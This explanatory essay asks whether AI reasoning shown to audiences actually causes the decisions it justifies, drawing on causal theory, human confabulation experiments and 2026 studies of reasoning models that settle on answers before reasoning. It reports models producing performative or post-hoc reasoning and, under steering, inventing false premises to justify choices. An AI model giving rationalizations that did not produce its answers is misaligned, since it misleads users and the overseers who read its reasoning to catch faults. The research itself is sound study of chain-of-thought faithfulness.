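# When AI reasoning is shown to justify a decision it did not cause

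## What it takes for displayed reasoning to cause a decision

Displayed deliberation is reasoning that a machine produces, or that people attribute to one, and that an audience sees as the basis for a decision. For example, a bank sends a refused applicant a computer-written paragraph about their income, a court file lists factors beside a risk score, or a chatbot prints several hundred words of working before it answers. Readers naturally assume that the reasoning helped produce the decision, and that different reasoning would have led to a different one. That is sometimes true, but in other cases the decision would have been the same whatever the reasoning had concluded.

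Most of the machines in question are language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word. Companies then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so it often helps if the model first writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the school example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 from the Pythagorean theorem, and then adds the three sides to reach 30. Because the 13 is already written down, the last step is easy addition. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

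### What the audience gets to see

How much of this reasoning a reader sees depends on the company. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's model outputs a chain of thought before the final answer, according to its documentation page *Thinking Mode*. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, never releases the raw text. Customers get a summary written by a different model, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, and on its recent models they get an empty field unless they ask for the summary. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning and returns a summary only on request. In a sample from its documentation for the question "What is the capital of France?", the summary describes a plan to add a hint of the city's history, art and culture, but the answer is "The capital of France is Paris."

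This kind of summary cannot have influenced the answer, because the model that did the thinking never receives it, as Anthropic states explicitly for its own models. The summary may still accurately describe reasoning that did influence the answer.

A model or a person can also write an explanation after the decision is made, and the result can look just like the reasoning that led to it. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) used a prompt to turn a model's long raw reasoning into a short text with three alternative reasons supporting the final decision. The prompt asked for a first-person narrative that would read as if the writer were figuring things out in the moment. This had a sound purpose, since the experiment needed readable reasoning to show to people, but anyone could use the same prompt to produce a post-hoc rationalization, which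 is a set of reasons written for a decision already made and presented as if they had led to it.

Some displays include output from several models. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, who may be a person or another model. A panel collects verdicts from several models and reports the majority or the average.

### The counterfactual test

A decision input is anything that would have changed the decision had it come out differently. Displayed reasoning counts as an input if the decision would have changed had the reasoning reached the opposite conclusion.

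The philosopher David Lewis wrote, "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference," meaning a difference from what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out his theory. To work out what would have happened without an event, Lewis holds the past fixed up to that event and changes only the event. To test whether a written assessment caused a bank to reject a loan, we should therefore change the assessment and leave the application alone. It may be true that if the assessment had been favorable, the applicant's income must have been higher, and the bank would then have approved the loan. But this reasons backward from the assessment to its own cause. Every rationalization would pass a test run that way, because the application shapes both the assessment and the decision.

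An input can matter to a decision without ever changing the outcome. A working smoke alarm may hang in a hallway for ten years without ringing, yet it is a real check on whether the family stays in bed, since smoke would have set it off and the family would have gone outside. An alarm with a dead battery would leave the same ten-year record, and somebody has to press the test button to tell the two apart. Similarly, if a review step has approved every case so far, its record fits both a careful review of good cases and a review that everyone ignores.

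### Two paths from prompt to answer

In a language model, information can get from the question to the answer by two routes.

```
prompt ────► written reasoning ────► answer
   │                                    ▲
   └────────────────────────────────────┘
```

Displayed reasoning causes a decision when the model writes out its reasoning and then bases its answer on it. The model can also get its answer directly from the prompt, in which case the displayed reasoning has no effect on the answer. An ordinary model can always do this, because the prompt remains available while it writes its answer.

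Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use this picture to pin down faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they ask for three properties:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C) is low. Once you know the reasoning, little uncertainty remains about the answer.
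- Completeness: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Once you know the reasoning, the prompt carries almost no further information about the answer.
- Necessity: A depends causally on C, so that altering the reasoning alters the answer.

Necessity and the counterfactual test are the same requirement. Jia and colleagues stress that nobody can establish necessity from transcripts alone. A paragraph that ends "so the bank should refuse this application" predicts refusal perfectly, even if the model decided to refuse before writing it. To establish necessity, someone has to change the paragraph and see whether the decision changes.

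Both paths can carry traffic at once. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, planted hints in multiple-choice questions, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and then split the effect of the hint in two. Let x be the plain question and x′ the question with the hint, c the reasoning that the model wrote for x and c′ the reasoning that it wrote for x′, and p the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. Averaged over questions:

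direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

To measure the direct effect, the researchers added the hint but kept the old reasoning. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint and pasted in the reasoning it had produced. That reasoning never mentioned the professor, yet it still shifted the answer in all three small models and on all three question sets. The direct and indirect effects were often similar in size, so the most accurate conclusion may be that the reasoning partly caused the answer.

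Plausible reasoning text can have almost no influence on the answer. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) found such cases by overwriting the model's internal states for the reasoning text and comparing the damage with that from matched control overwrites.

*Correlation or Causation* (2025) represents an ordinary model with three variables (instruction, written reasoning and answer). For reasoning models, it adds a fourth, the long thinking that comes before the visible reasoning. Someone who reads only the visible reasoning may be reading text that the model wrote after it had already reached the answer in its thinking.

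Even the results of direct intervention can be disputed. Jia and colleagues tried to measure whether a model's reasoning was necessary for its answers by blocking the model's access to that reasoning and recording how much the answers changed. This measure ranked two models in the opposite order from the external measure used to check it, which was how often each model's reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. But Zaman and Srivastava reject checks of that kind because reasoning that leaves out a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful, so it is hard to say which of the two measures failed.

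### A hundred loans

Suppose a bank has a language model assess 100 loan applications. For each one, the model writes a paragraph of reasoning and then a verdict, and the bank sends both to the applicant. To test whether the reasoning affects the verdict, an auditor rewrites each paragraph to support the opposite verdict and leaves the application unchanged. The model then continues from the rewritten paragraph, and six of the 100 verdicts change.

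The auditor needs a control before relying on those six changes. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the auditor should also rerun the 100 cases with the original paragraphs. If two verdicts change anyway, the reversal accounts for only about four of the six. (Lewis allowed for chance in a similar way. He held that an event can depend on a cause if it would have been much less likely without that cause.) The sample is also small, so six changes in 100 are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 3 to 12 percent.

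If the six cases hold up, the paragraph was an input to those decisions, and an applicant who could have shown that it was mistaken would have had a real chance of a different result. In the other 94, the auditor changed the paragraph and the decision stayed the same, so the bank should not tell those applicants that its decision depended on the paragraph.

How much six changes in 100 matter depends on which applications changed. If 90 of the applications were clear-cut and all six changes came from the ten close ones, then the written reasoning decided most of the close cases. Real models show a similar pattern. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a small Google model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, cut off the rest and made the model continue. The model then gave wrong answers in 3.9 percent of cases on school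 mathematics, 22.3 percent on knowledge questions and 40.9 percent on hard reasoning problems. These rates are not fully comparable, because the mathematics problems got wrong numbers or operators while the others got misleading sentences. But when Jia and Mu put numerical errors into harder, multistep arithmetic, the rate reached 64.5 percent, so difficulty seems to account for most of the gap.

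Their experiment also shows how little you can infer from an unchanged answer. Sometimes the model ignored the corrupted step. At other times it flagged the error and corrected it, writing, for example, "wait, the problem says 3, not 7." When it did so, the corrupted step clearly affected what the model wrote, though not its final answer. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort these continuations, and the share it classed as ignoring the corruption ranged from 4 to 89 percent depending on the wording of its instructions. The auditor's 94 will contain some of the same mixture, because a model is likely to correct a reversed paragraph that praises the finances of a bankrupt applicant.

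A decision can have several causes, each sufficient on its own. In the case of the bankrupt applicant, the original paragraph gave the bankruptcy as grounds for refusal and would have produced a refusal by itself. The bankruptcy record in the file would also have done so, directly along the lower path. If the auditor reverses the paragraph, the file still produces a refusal, and if the auditor blanks out the record, the paragraph still does. Both tests come back negative, but that doesn't mean nothing caused the refusal. The auditor has to change both at once, or hide the file at the final step and check whether the paragraph alone still produces a refusal.

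A cause can bring about something that would have happened without it, which philosophers call preemption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other, seeing this, does not. The shot kills the dictator, but the second assassin would have done so otherwise. The same could happen at a bank if a loan officer had resolved to refuse an applicant whenever the model did not. If the model's reasoning leads to a refusal, it causes that refusal, even though the applicant would have been refused anyway. The counterfactual test would not count the reasoning as a cause, so it is stricter than everyday talk about causes. The strict test is the useful one for the applicant, because refuting the model's reasoning would not have changed the decision.

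### How reasoning comes to be idle

If the reversal test is negative and no second sufficient cause explains the result, the next question is what caused the decision. There are at least three possibilities, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

The model may have computed its answer before it wrote the displayed reasoning. Some experiments look for this with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal activations before the model writes it.

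A factor that the paragraph leaves out, such as the applicant's postcode, may instead have caused the verdict. To test this, the auditor should change only the postcode and see whether the verdict changes.

Displayed reasoning may also fail to cause a decision because someone else had already fixed the outcome. Suppose a bank's head office had told its branches to stop lending in a certain town, and the model's reasoning was sent out with refusals that the branches would have issued anyway. The reasoning might be wholly faithful to the model's own verdict, so no experiment on the model would reveal a problem. The evidence would be in memos, dates and staff testimony. Research on faithfulness doesn't cover this possibility because it treats the model's answer as the final outcome, while in an institution that answer is often only one part of the record behind a decision.

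### Legitimation theater

Legitimation theater is displayed deliberation that makes a decision more acceptable to its audience even though the decision did not depend on it. The term excludes reasoning that did not affect the decision if nobody sees it or finds it persuasive. It also excludes persuasive reasoning if a contrary deliberation would have changed the outcome. The definition does not require intent to deceive, so the bank's staff may sincerely believe the paragraphs they send.

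One awkward consequence is that the bankrupt applicant's paragraph counts as theater if it makes the refusal easier to accept, even though the reason it gave would have been enough for a refusal. The complaint against the bank is weaker in this case than in the case of the blacklisted town, where the stated reason might not have been enough.

Writing about government, Boswell (2008) argued in *The political functions of expert knowledge* that organizations use expert research for more than deciding what to do. Being seen to draw on research can strengthen an organization's standing, which Boswell calls a legitimizing function, and research can lend authority to a policy the organization already prefers, which Boswell calls a substantiating function. A model's reasoning can serve both functions, and a model can generate new reasoning for every letter an organization sends.

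Three other failings are easy to confuse with theater: error, pretext and rubber-stamping. A model that misreads an income of 52,000 as 25,000 and refuses the loan because of it has made an error, but the refusal still depended on its reasoning. A pretext is a reason given to hide the real one. It requires intent, which theater does not, and a pretext that convinces nobody is still a pretext, although it fails as theater. Rubber-stamping is a failing of the reviewer. An officer who signs every verdict unread provides no human check, but the model's reasoning may still have caused every verdict.

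"More acceptable" also needs clarifying, because legitimacy has two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate if its members believe in it. In the normative sense, legitimacy depends on whether power is justified. Applied to a single decision, perceived legitimacy is how far people accept the decision as rightly made, and normative legitimacy is whether it deserves that acceptance. Theater, by definition, raises perceived legitimacy. Its effect on normative legitimacy is open to dispute, since some hold that good reasons justify a decision no matter what caused it.

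There is reason to expect that people will more readily accept a decision when they are shown reasoning for it, even if that reasoning did not cause it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) draws on procedural-justice research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, according to which people more readily accept decisions, even unfavorable ones, when authorities give intelligible explanations that signal neutrality, voice and respect. An explanation can signal these things even if it played no part in the decision.

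The political theorist David Beetham argued, against Weber, that power over people is legitimate because "it can be justified in terms of their beliefs," and not simply because they believe in it. His objection has some force here. Applicants who accept a refusal because they think the bank weighed the reasons in the letter are relying on a factual belief about how the bank decided. If that belief is false, they may still accept the refusal, but the bank cannot justify it to them by appealing to that belief.

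### Five questions for any case

1. What did the audience see? A raw trace, a summary, a later explanation, a score, a debate and a panel verdict stand at different distances from whatever produced the decision.
2. Who was the audience? A refused applicant wants to know whether to appeal. An engineer who reads traces to catch a misbehaving model needs the text to be part of how the model works, or there is nothing in it to catch.
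3. What moved the decision? The displayed reasoning is one candidate, alongside an earlier answer, an unstated factor and another person's order.
4. How does anyone know? Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, writes about models that give accounts of human choices, but the warning applies more widely. A system that predicts a choice well and then narrates it persuasively can score highly on accuracy and on plausibility without having identified why the choice occurred. Better evidence comes from an intervention on the reasoning, or from records that date the decision.
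5. What acceptance did the display win? The way to find out is to compare reactions to the same decision with and without the display. In many real cases nobody has made that comparison, and then the decision's lack of dependence on the reasoning may be well established while the theater remains a guess.

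## People who explain choices they did not make

Psychologists were testing people's explanations of their own decisions long before language models existed. They can learn more from a card trick than from a questionnaire, because they know that the person never made the choice they are explaining.

### The card trick

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On some trials they cheated:

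1. The experimenter held up two photographs. Behind each one sat a second card showing the other face.
2. The participant pointed at a face.
3. The experimenter laid the pictures down and slid a card across the table. This was the hidden card with the rejected face, and the experimenter's sleeve covered the photograph that the participant had picked.
4. The participant picked up the card and immediately explained why they had chosen this face.

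The chosen face was out of sight for about two seconds. Each participant judged 15 pairs, and the experimenter switched the cards on three of them. Participants also explained three choices where the cards had not been switched. Some had two seconds to choose, some had five, and some could take as long as they liked.

The researchers excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 switched trials. Participants noticed 46 of these (13 percent) immediately. Afterward the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions, then revealed the trick and let anyone who had been suspicious pick out the doubtful cards. Even on the most generous count, participants caught no more than 26 percent of the switches. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. When the researchers described such an experiment as a hypothetical, 84 percent of the people who had noticed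 nothing said they would have spotted the switch.

Some explanations fitted only the substituted face. The paper's example is a person who picks a blond woman, receives a dark-haired one, and says they chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original face, and so still reflected the real choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman praised her smile. Others, such as "she has a nice face", would suit anybody.

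Independent raters then scored the explanations without knowing which trials were switched. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and switched choices. Length and laughter didn't differ either. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but only in 5 percent of those explanations.

These remarks were short, averaging 38 characters after a switch, and concerned a choice with nothing at stake. The researchers knew only which face a person had preferred, and had no independent knowledge of why. The experiment therefore proves that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they never made, but not that the reasons they gave for their real choices were false. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people normally invent their explanations, and that anyone who claims an explanation is truthful has to argue for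 it. They call this a radical reading, and their data neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### Switching moral and political opinions

People might be more careful about their principles than about faces. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to it, exposing the opposite statements beside the same ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from mass surveillance of email now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

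Participants caught a little under half of the reversals, a higher rate than with faces. But 69 percent accepted at least one, and 53 percent argued against their original view clearly enough that all three raters agreed they had done so. Participants noticed reversals more often when their opinions were strong, but they still missed a third of them when they had marked the very end of the scale.

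The explanations can also change what people think next. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment before Sweden's 2010 election in which researchers secretly altered people's answers to a policy survey so that the total favored the political bloc they opposed. Participants corrected only 22 percent of the altered answers they had to explain. When they then rated their voting intention again on a 100-point scale, it had moved an average of 15.9 points toward that bloc, compared with 1.7 points in a group whose answers were left unaltered.

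That second result did not hold up in Argentina, where Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues tried the method before the 2015 presidential election (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017). People again missed more than half of the altered answers, both in the street and in a much larger online version. But nobody in the street experiment changed their intended vote, and online, 5 percent of the people whose answers were altered changed theirs, barely more than the 3.9 percent in the control group. The country was sharply divided at the time, and several participants told the researchers that they felt too strongly to vote for the other party.

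How often people notice that their answers were changed also depends on how the change is made. Americans corrected 12 percent of the alterations in one experiment in *Depolarizing American voters* and 41 percent in another. One explanation the paper offers is that people don't expect answers on a paper form to change, so when they see an answer on their own sheet, they infer that it must be what they think. If so, they are reasoning sensibly from false evidence about themselves.

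### Guessing at one's own motives

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that when people are asked why they did something, they usually report what would plausibly cause such a choice, without consulting any memory of how they decided. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue this line of work, which was often cited but rarely pursued.

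Nisbett and Wilson ran one of their studies in a store, presenting it as a consumer survey. They asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson had not planned to study position and weren't sure why it mattered, and they conceded that some people may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly.

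A more elaborate experiment, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, tested where such explanations come from. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counselor. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had superb grades, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant on four qualities and then reported how much each fact had influenced each rating. Because only some readers were given each fact, the researchers could work out its true average effect. They also asked people who had never seen the file to guess how facts like these would influence such ratings.

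| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers explained their intelligence ratings very accurately, but the outsiders guessed just as well what had influenced those ratings, since everyone knows that good grades make a person seem clever. For the other three qualities, both groups were wrong in much the same ways. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate explanation shows insight into one's own thinking only if it is more accurate than a stranger's guess.

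### The interpreter

In some patients, the part of the brain that produces speech has no access to the cause of an action. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the brain. The left half usually produces speech, and the right half controls the left hand. After the surgery, a word flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right half.

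In the 1970s the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues studied a patient who could read with both halves of his brain but speak only with the left. They flashed the command "stand up" to the right half, and he stood. When asked why, he answered, "Oh, I needed to stretch." LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, call this pure confabulation, because the left half had never received the command.

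In the best-known case, which *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* retells, a patient saw two pictures at once. The left half of the brain saw a chicken claw and the right half saw a snow scene. The patient then pointed to matching cards, a chicken with the right hand and a shovel with the left. The left half, which controls speech, had not seen the snow scene but could see the shovel, and the patient explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

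Gazzaniga attributed these stories to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain that makes sense of whatever the person has just done. According to LeDoux and colleagues, the researchers used the theory of cognitive dissonance to explain the stories. In their account, the patient finds his body doing something he didn't start, the mismatch is unpleasant, and giving a reason relieves the discomfort.

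Confabulation is easy to establish in split-brain patients because surgery cut the connection that could have carried information about the true cause to the speaking hemisphere. Most people still have that connection, which limits how far the finding extends. The interpreter may work the same way in everyone, but a healthy person explaining a decision might have real information about its cause.

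### How often are people right about themselves?

In 1978, the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson's paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that several of its studies used unsuitable statistics. They reanalyzed the job applicant experiment and found clear evidence that readers did have access to what had influenced them. The original figures warrant caution because each correlation in the table compares averages for just five facts, and one unusual fact could shift it a long way.

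Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They openly acknowledged this, and added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. But cases chosen this way can't be used to estimate how often people give wrong explanations for their own behavior in ordinary life.

The timing of an explanation also matters. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended verbal reports as data, but they separated what people say while working on a problem from their later answers to questions about it. Thinking aloud can record what a person is attending to at that moment, whereas asking "Why did you choose her?" prompts the person to come up with a theory. In the experiments with faces, surveys and stockings, researchers asked for explanations afterward. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that interrupting people in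 the middle of a decision, or coaching them to watch their own thinking, might give better results. A language model produces its chain of thought before its answer, so the timing is closer to thinking aloud than to the remarks about the switched faces, though timing alone doesn't make the chain of thought accurate.

People may also detect more changes than they report. In the Argentine online experiment, participants were less confident in the altered answers even when they didn't correct them, which Rieznik and colleagues interpret as unconscious detection. But the program always moved an altered answer to just past the middle of the scale, so participants may have been less confident because people feel less sure of opinions near the middle.

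The critics seem right that people often have some access to their reasons, but the experiments show that a fluent, confident explanation is poor evidence of such access.

### What rationalizing might be good for

People may invent reasons so readily because finding the cause of a decision was never the main function of reasoning. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved for argument, so that people could persuade others and judge what others tell them. That would explain why people are so good at finding support for a conclusion they already hold. Reasoning is still useful on this account because listeners push back, and a group can reject a bad argument that satisfied the person who made it. In the moral survey, the experimenters stayed neutral and nobody pushed back, and Hall and colleagues observe that participants ended up directing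 their arguments at themselves.

Fiery Cushman offered a different defense in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020). Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct and social norms, which can carry useful information that the person has never put into words. Suppose a hiker turns back from a frozen lake out of unease, and afterward decides that the ice must have been thin. No belief about the ice caused the hiker to turn back, so this is a false account of the decision. But the unease may have been a response to real signs of danger, and the hiker can now use the belief to make later decisions or warn others. For this reason, Cushman calls rationalization a useful fiction.

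The defense works only if the action was the person's own and came from a good instinct or habit. The Swedish voters met neither condition, because they drew new political views from answers that an experimenter had written for them. Even in the hiker's case, the benefit is a better belief about ice, and the hiker's explanation for turning back is still wrong.

### Knowing the real cause

Researchers usually have no way to challenge what people say about their own reasons, as Johansson and colleagues point out. Gazzaniga's team, however, could call the stretching story false because they had flashed the command themselves. Nisbett and Bellows could check their readers' reports because they had decided which of them would learn about the spilled coffee. Johansson and colleagues knew only which face a person had pointed at, but that was enough to rule out any reason that fitted only the other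 face.

Researchers who steer a language model's decision and then read its justification know what changed the decision, just as experimenters know when they have switched a participant's choice. This is much harder to know in an institution, for instance when a judge decides first and writes the reasons later. A refused loan applicant has only the bank's explanation to go on, and raters who had only the participants' words scored explanations of real and switched choices alike.

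## Reasoning models that settle on an answer before they reason

Researchers can stop a language model partway through its reasoning and make it answer, rewrite the text it has produced so far, or read and alter its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. They cannot do these things to a person who is explaining a choice. In 2026 several teams used these methods to test whether models work out their answers in the written steps or have effectively settled on them beforehand.

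### Four tests

Suppose a model normally writes forty sentences of reasoning before it answers a multiple-choice question. Researchers have four common ways to test whether those sentences matter:

1. In early answering, they cut the text off after, say, sentence ten and make the model answer immediately. If it gives the same answer as it does after forty sentences, it did not need the other thirty to get there.
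2. In probing, they record activations from many runs, together with the answers that followed, and train a probe to predict the answer from the activations. If the probe is usually right at sentence ten, the activations already carry information about the answer.
3. In error insertion, they change a number or a claim in sentence ten and let the model continue. If the answer changes, it depended on that sentence.
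4. In steering, they change the activations themselves. Subtracting the average activation in runs that ended in "no" from the average in runs that ended in "yes" gives a direction, v. During a new run, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push. If the answer flips, and an equally strong push in an unrelated direction leaves it alone, then activity along v can influence the answer.

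### Recall questions and graduate science

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that mostly requires recall, and the harder ones came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer by using a probe, by early answering, and by showing the text so far to another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could decline to name an answer if the text did not yet point to one.

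On the easier questions, the probe and early answering were already accurate when the reasoning began, and the model reading the text caught up only later. On the harder questions, all three started close to guessing and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference by comparing how quickly the probe and the model reading the text gained accuracy as the text went on. A value near zero means both improved at about the same rate, so the answer appeared in the text roughly when it appeared in the activations.

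| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-OSS still had a sizable gap on the harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning shows the answer as soon as the model settles on it.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model continues to write as if it were undecided. One question asked what people meant by the term "New World Order". Before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, the probe assigned one option a probability above 90 percent. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Their proposed explanation, which doesn't assume any pretense, is that developers train these models mainly to get the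 right answer, and that this training gives a model little reason to be brief or to announce an answer early.

One model may need to work through a question that another can answer from memory. When the researchers gave the easier questions to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probe could generally read the answer earlier in the larger of these models. In the smallest, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning.

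If the later text isn't needed, the model can stop sooner. Boppana and colleagues ended the reasoning once the probe's confidence passed a threshold, which cut up to 80 percent of the text on the easier questions and up to 30 percent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. On the harder questions, one setting for DeepSeek-R1 cut the text by half while keeping 97 percent of the original performance.

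### Choosing first and explaining afterward

Models also choose actions, such as whether to look something up or reply directly. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, gave two small reasoning models a user's request and a list of software tools, and trained a probe to predict whether the model would use one. They scored the probe by how often it ranked a random case where the model used a tool above a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe scored above 0.9 for both models on two sets of test requests. Its prediction at that point matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, the prediction changed during the reasoning.

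The researchers then steered the models toward or away from using a tool. Steering flipped between 7 and 79 percent of choices, depending on the model and the test set. At the strongest settings, with 100 cases in each condition, the results were:

| Model and test set | Flipped away from a tool | Flipped toward a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
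| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A push in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped nothing.

In one case, the user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. With steering, it also noted that the tool didn't fit the request, but wrote that the user might want the song played through the volume tool, and set the volume to 100. Steering had changed the model's choice, but the written reasoning justified that choice by what the user might want.

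Two other language models acted as judges and sorted the steered responses by type. In the When2Call cases where Qwen3-4B flipped toward a tool and both judges agreed on the type, 53 of 58 responses relied on invented facts, default values or user wishes. Most flips away from a tool showed longer hedging. In one, a model that had been ready to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton instead questioned whether the city name needed a state, and finally asked the user for more details. The judging was not blind to which response the researchers had steered, which may have affected the sorting.

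*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found a similar pattern in five small models not specially trained to reason. The models answered yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, sports and socially acceptable behavior. A probe read the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning began. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, it scored at least 0.98 on anachronisms and social behavior, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic. When steering produced a wrong answer, the reasoning often contained a false premise to support it, such as that the soccer player Lionel Messi plays basketball. In other cases the premises were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

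Cox and colleagues also tested what happened when they replaced the models' reasoning with other text. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the answers about anachronisms flipped in every model. The models could answer those questions without the reasoning, but contrary reasoning would have changed many of their answers. By the counterfactual test, the reasoning was therefore an input to those answers, so early commitment doesn't by itself mean that a displayed chain of thought is only for show.

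### Where the answer stops changing

A model may need the first part of its reasoning and not the rest. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the dividing line by forcing the model to answer after every sentence and measuring its confidence in each answer. They defined the boundary as the sentence where confidence rose most from the previous answer to the next. In one model, GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

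The boundary's position varied more by model family than by task difficulty. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of the text, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 percent. Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. This reasoning often contains hedging and rechecking, so it reads like continued deliberation.

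To check that the two sides of the boundary differ, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's solutions to competition mathematics problems. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent when they changed the same share after it. But changing half the later numbers lowered that figure to 72 percent, so "epiphenomenal" is too strong for some of that text. They also caution that the later text might help in ways that a forced answer cannot reveal, for instance in follow-up questions.

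Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked the same kind of lag in nine models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step they estimated from the model's activations whether it had committed to the correct answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. In 58 percent of the mismatches they detected, the internal signal had stopped changing but the text continued. Replacing the text of steps that showed only this pattern barely changed accuracy. Because the method tracks the correct answer, it shows less directly what happens when a model settles on a wrong one.

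Early commitment is most harmful when the answer is wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) tested a model that reads both images and text. In 33.8 percent of its errors on multiple-choice questions, the model had settled on the wrong answer by the midpoint of its reasoning. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Across 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Long reasoning barely helped, although nine of the ten correct answers came from runs that used it. In one typical run, the model compared walking speed, weather and effort, and only briefly mentioned where the car was.

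### When the written steps carry the load

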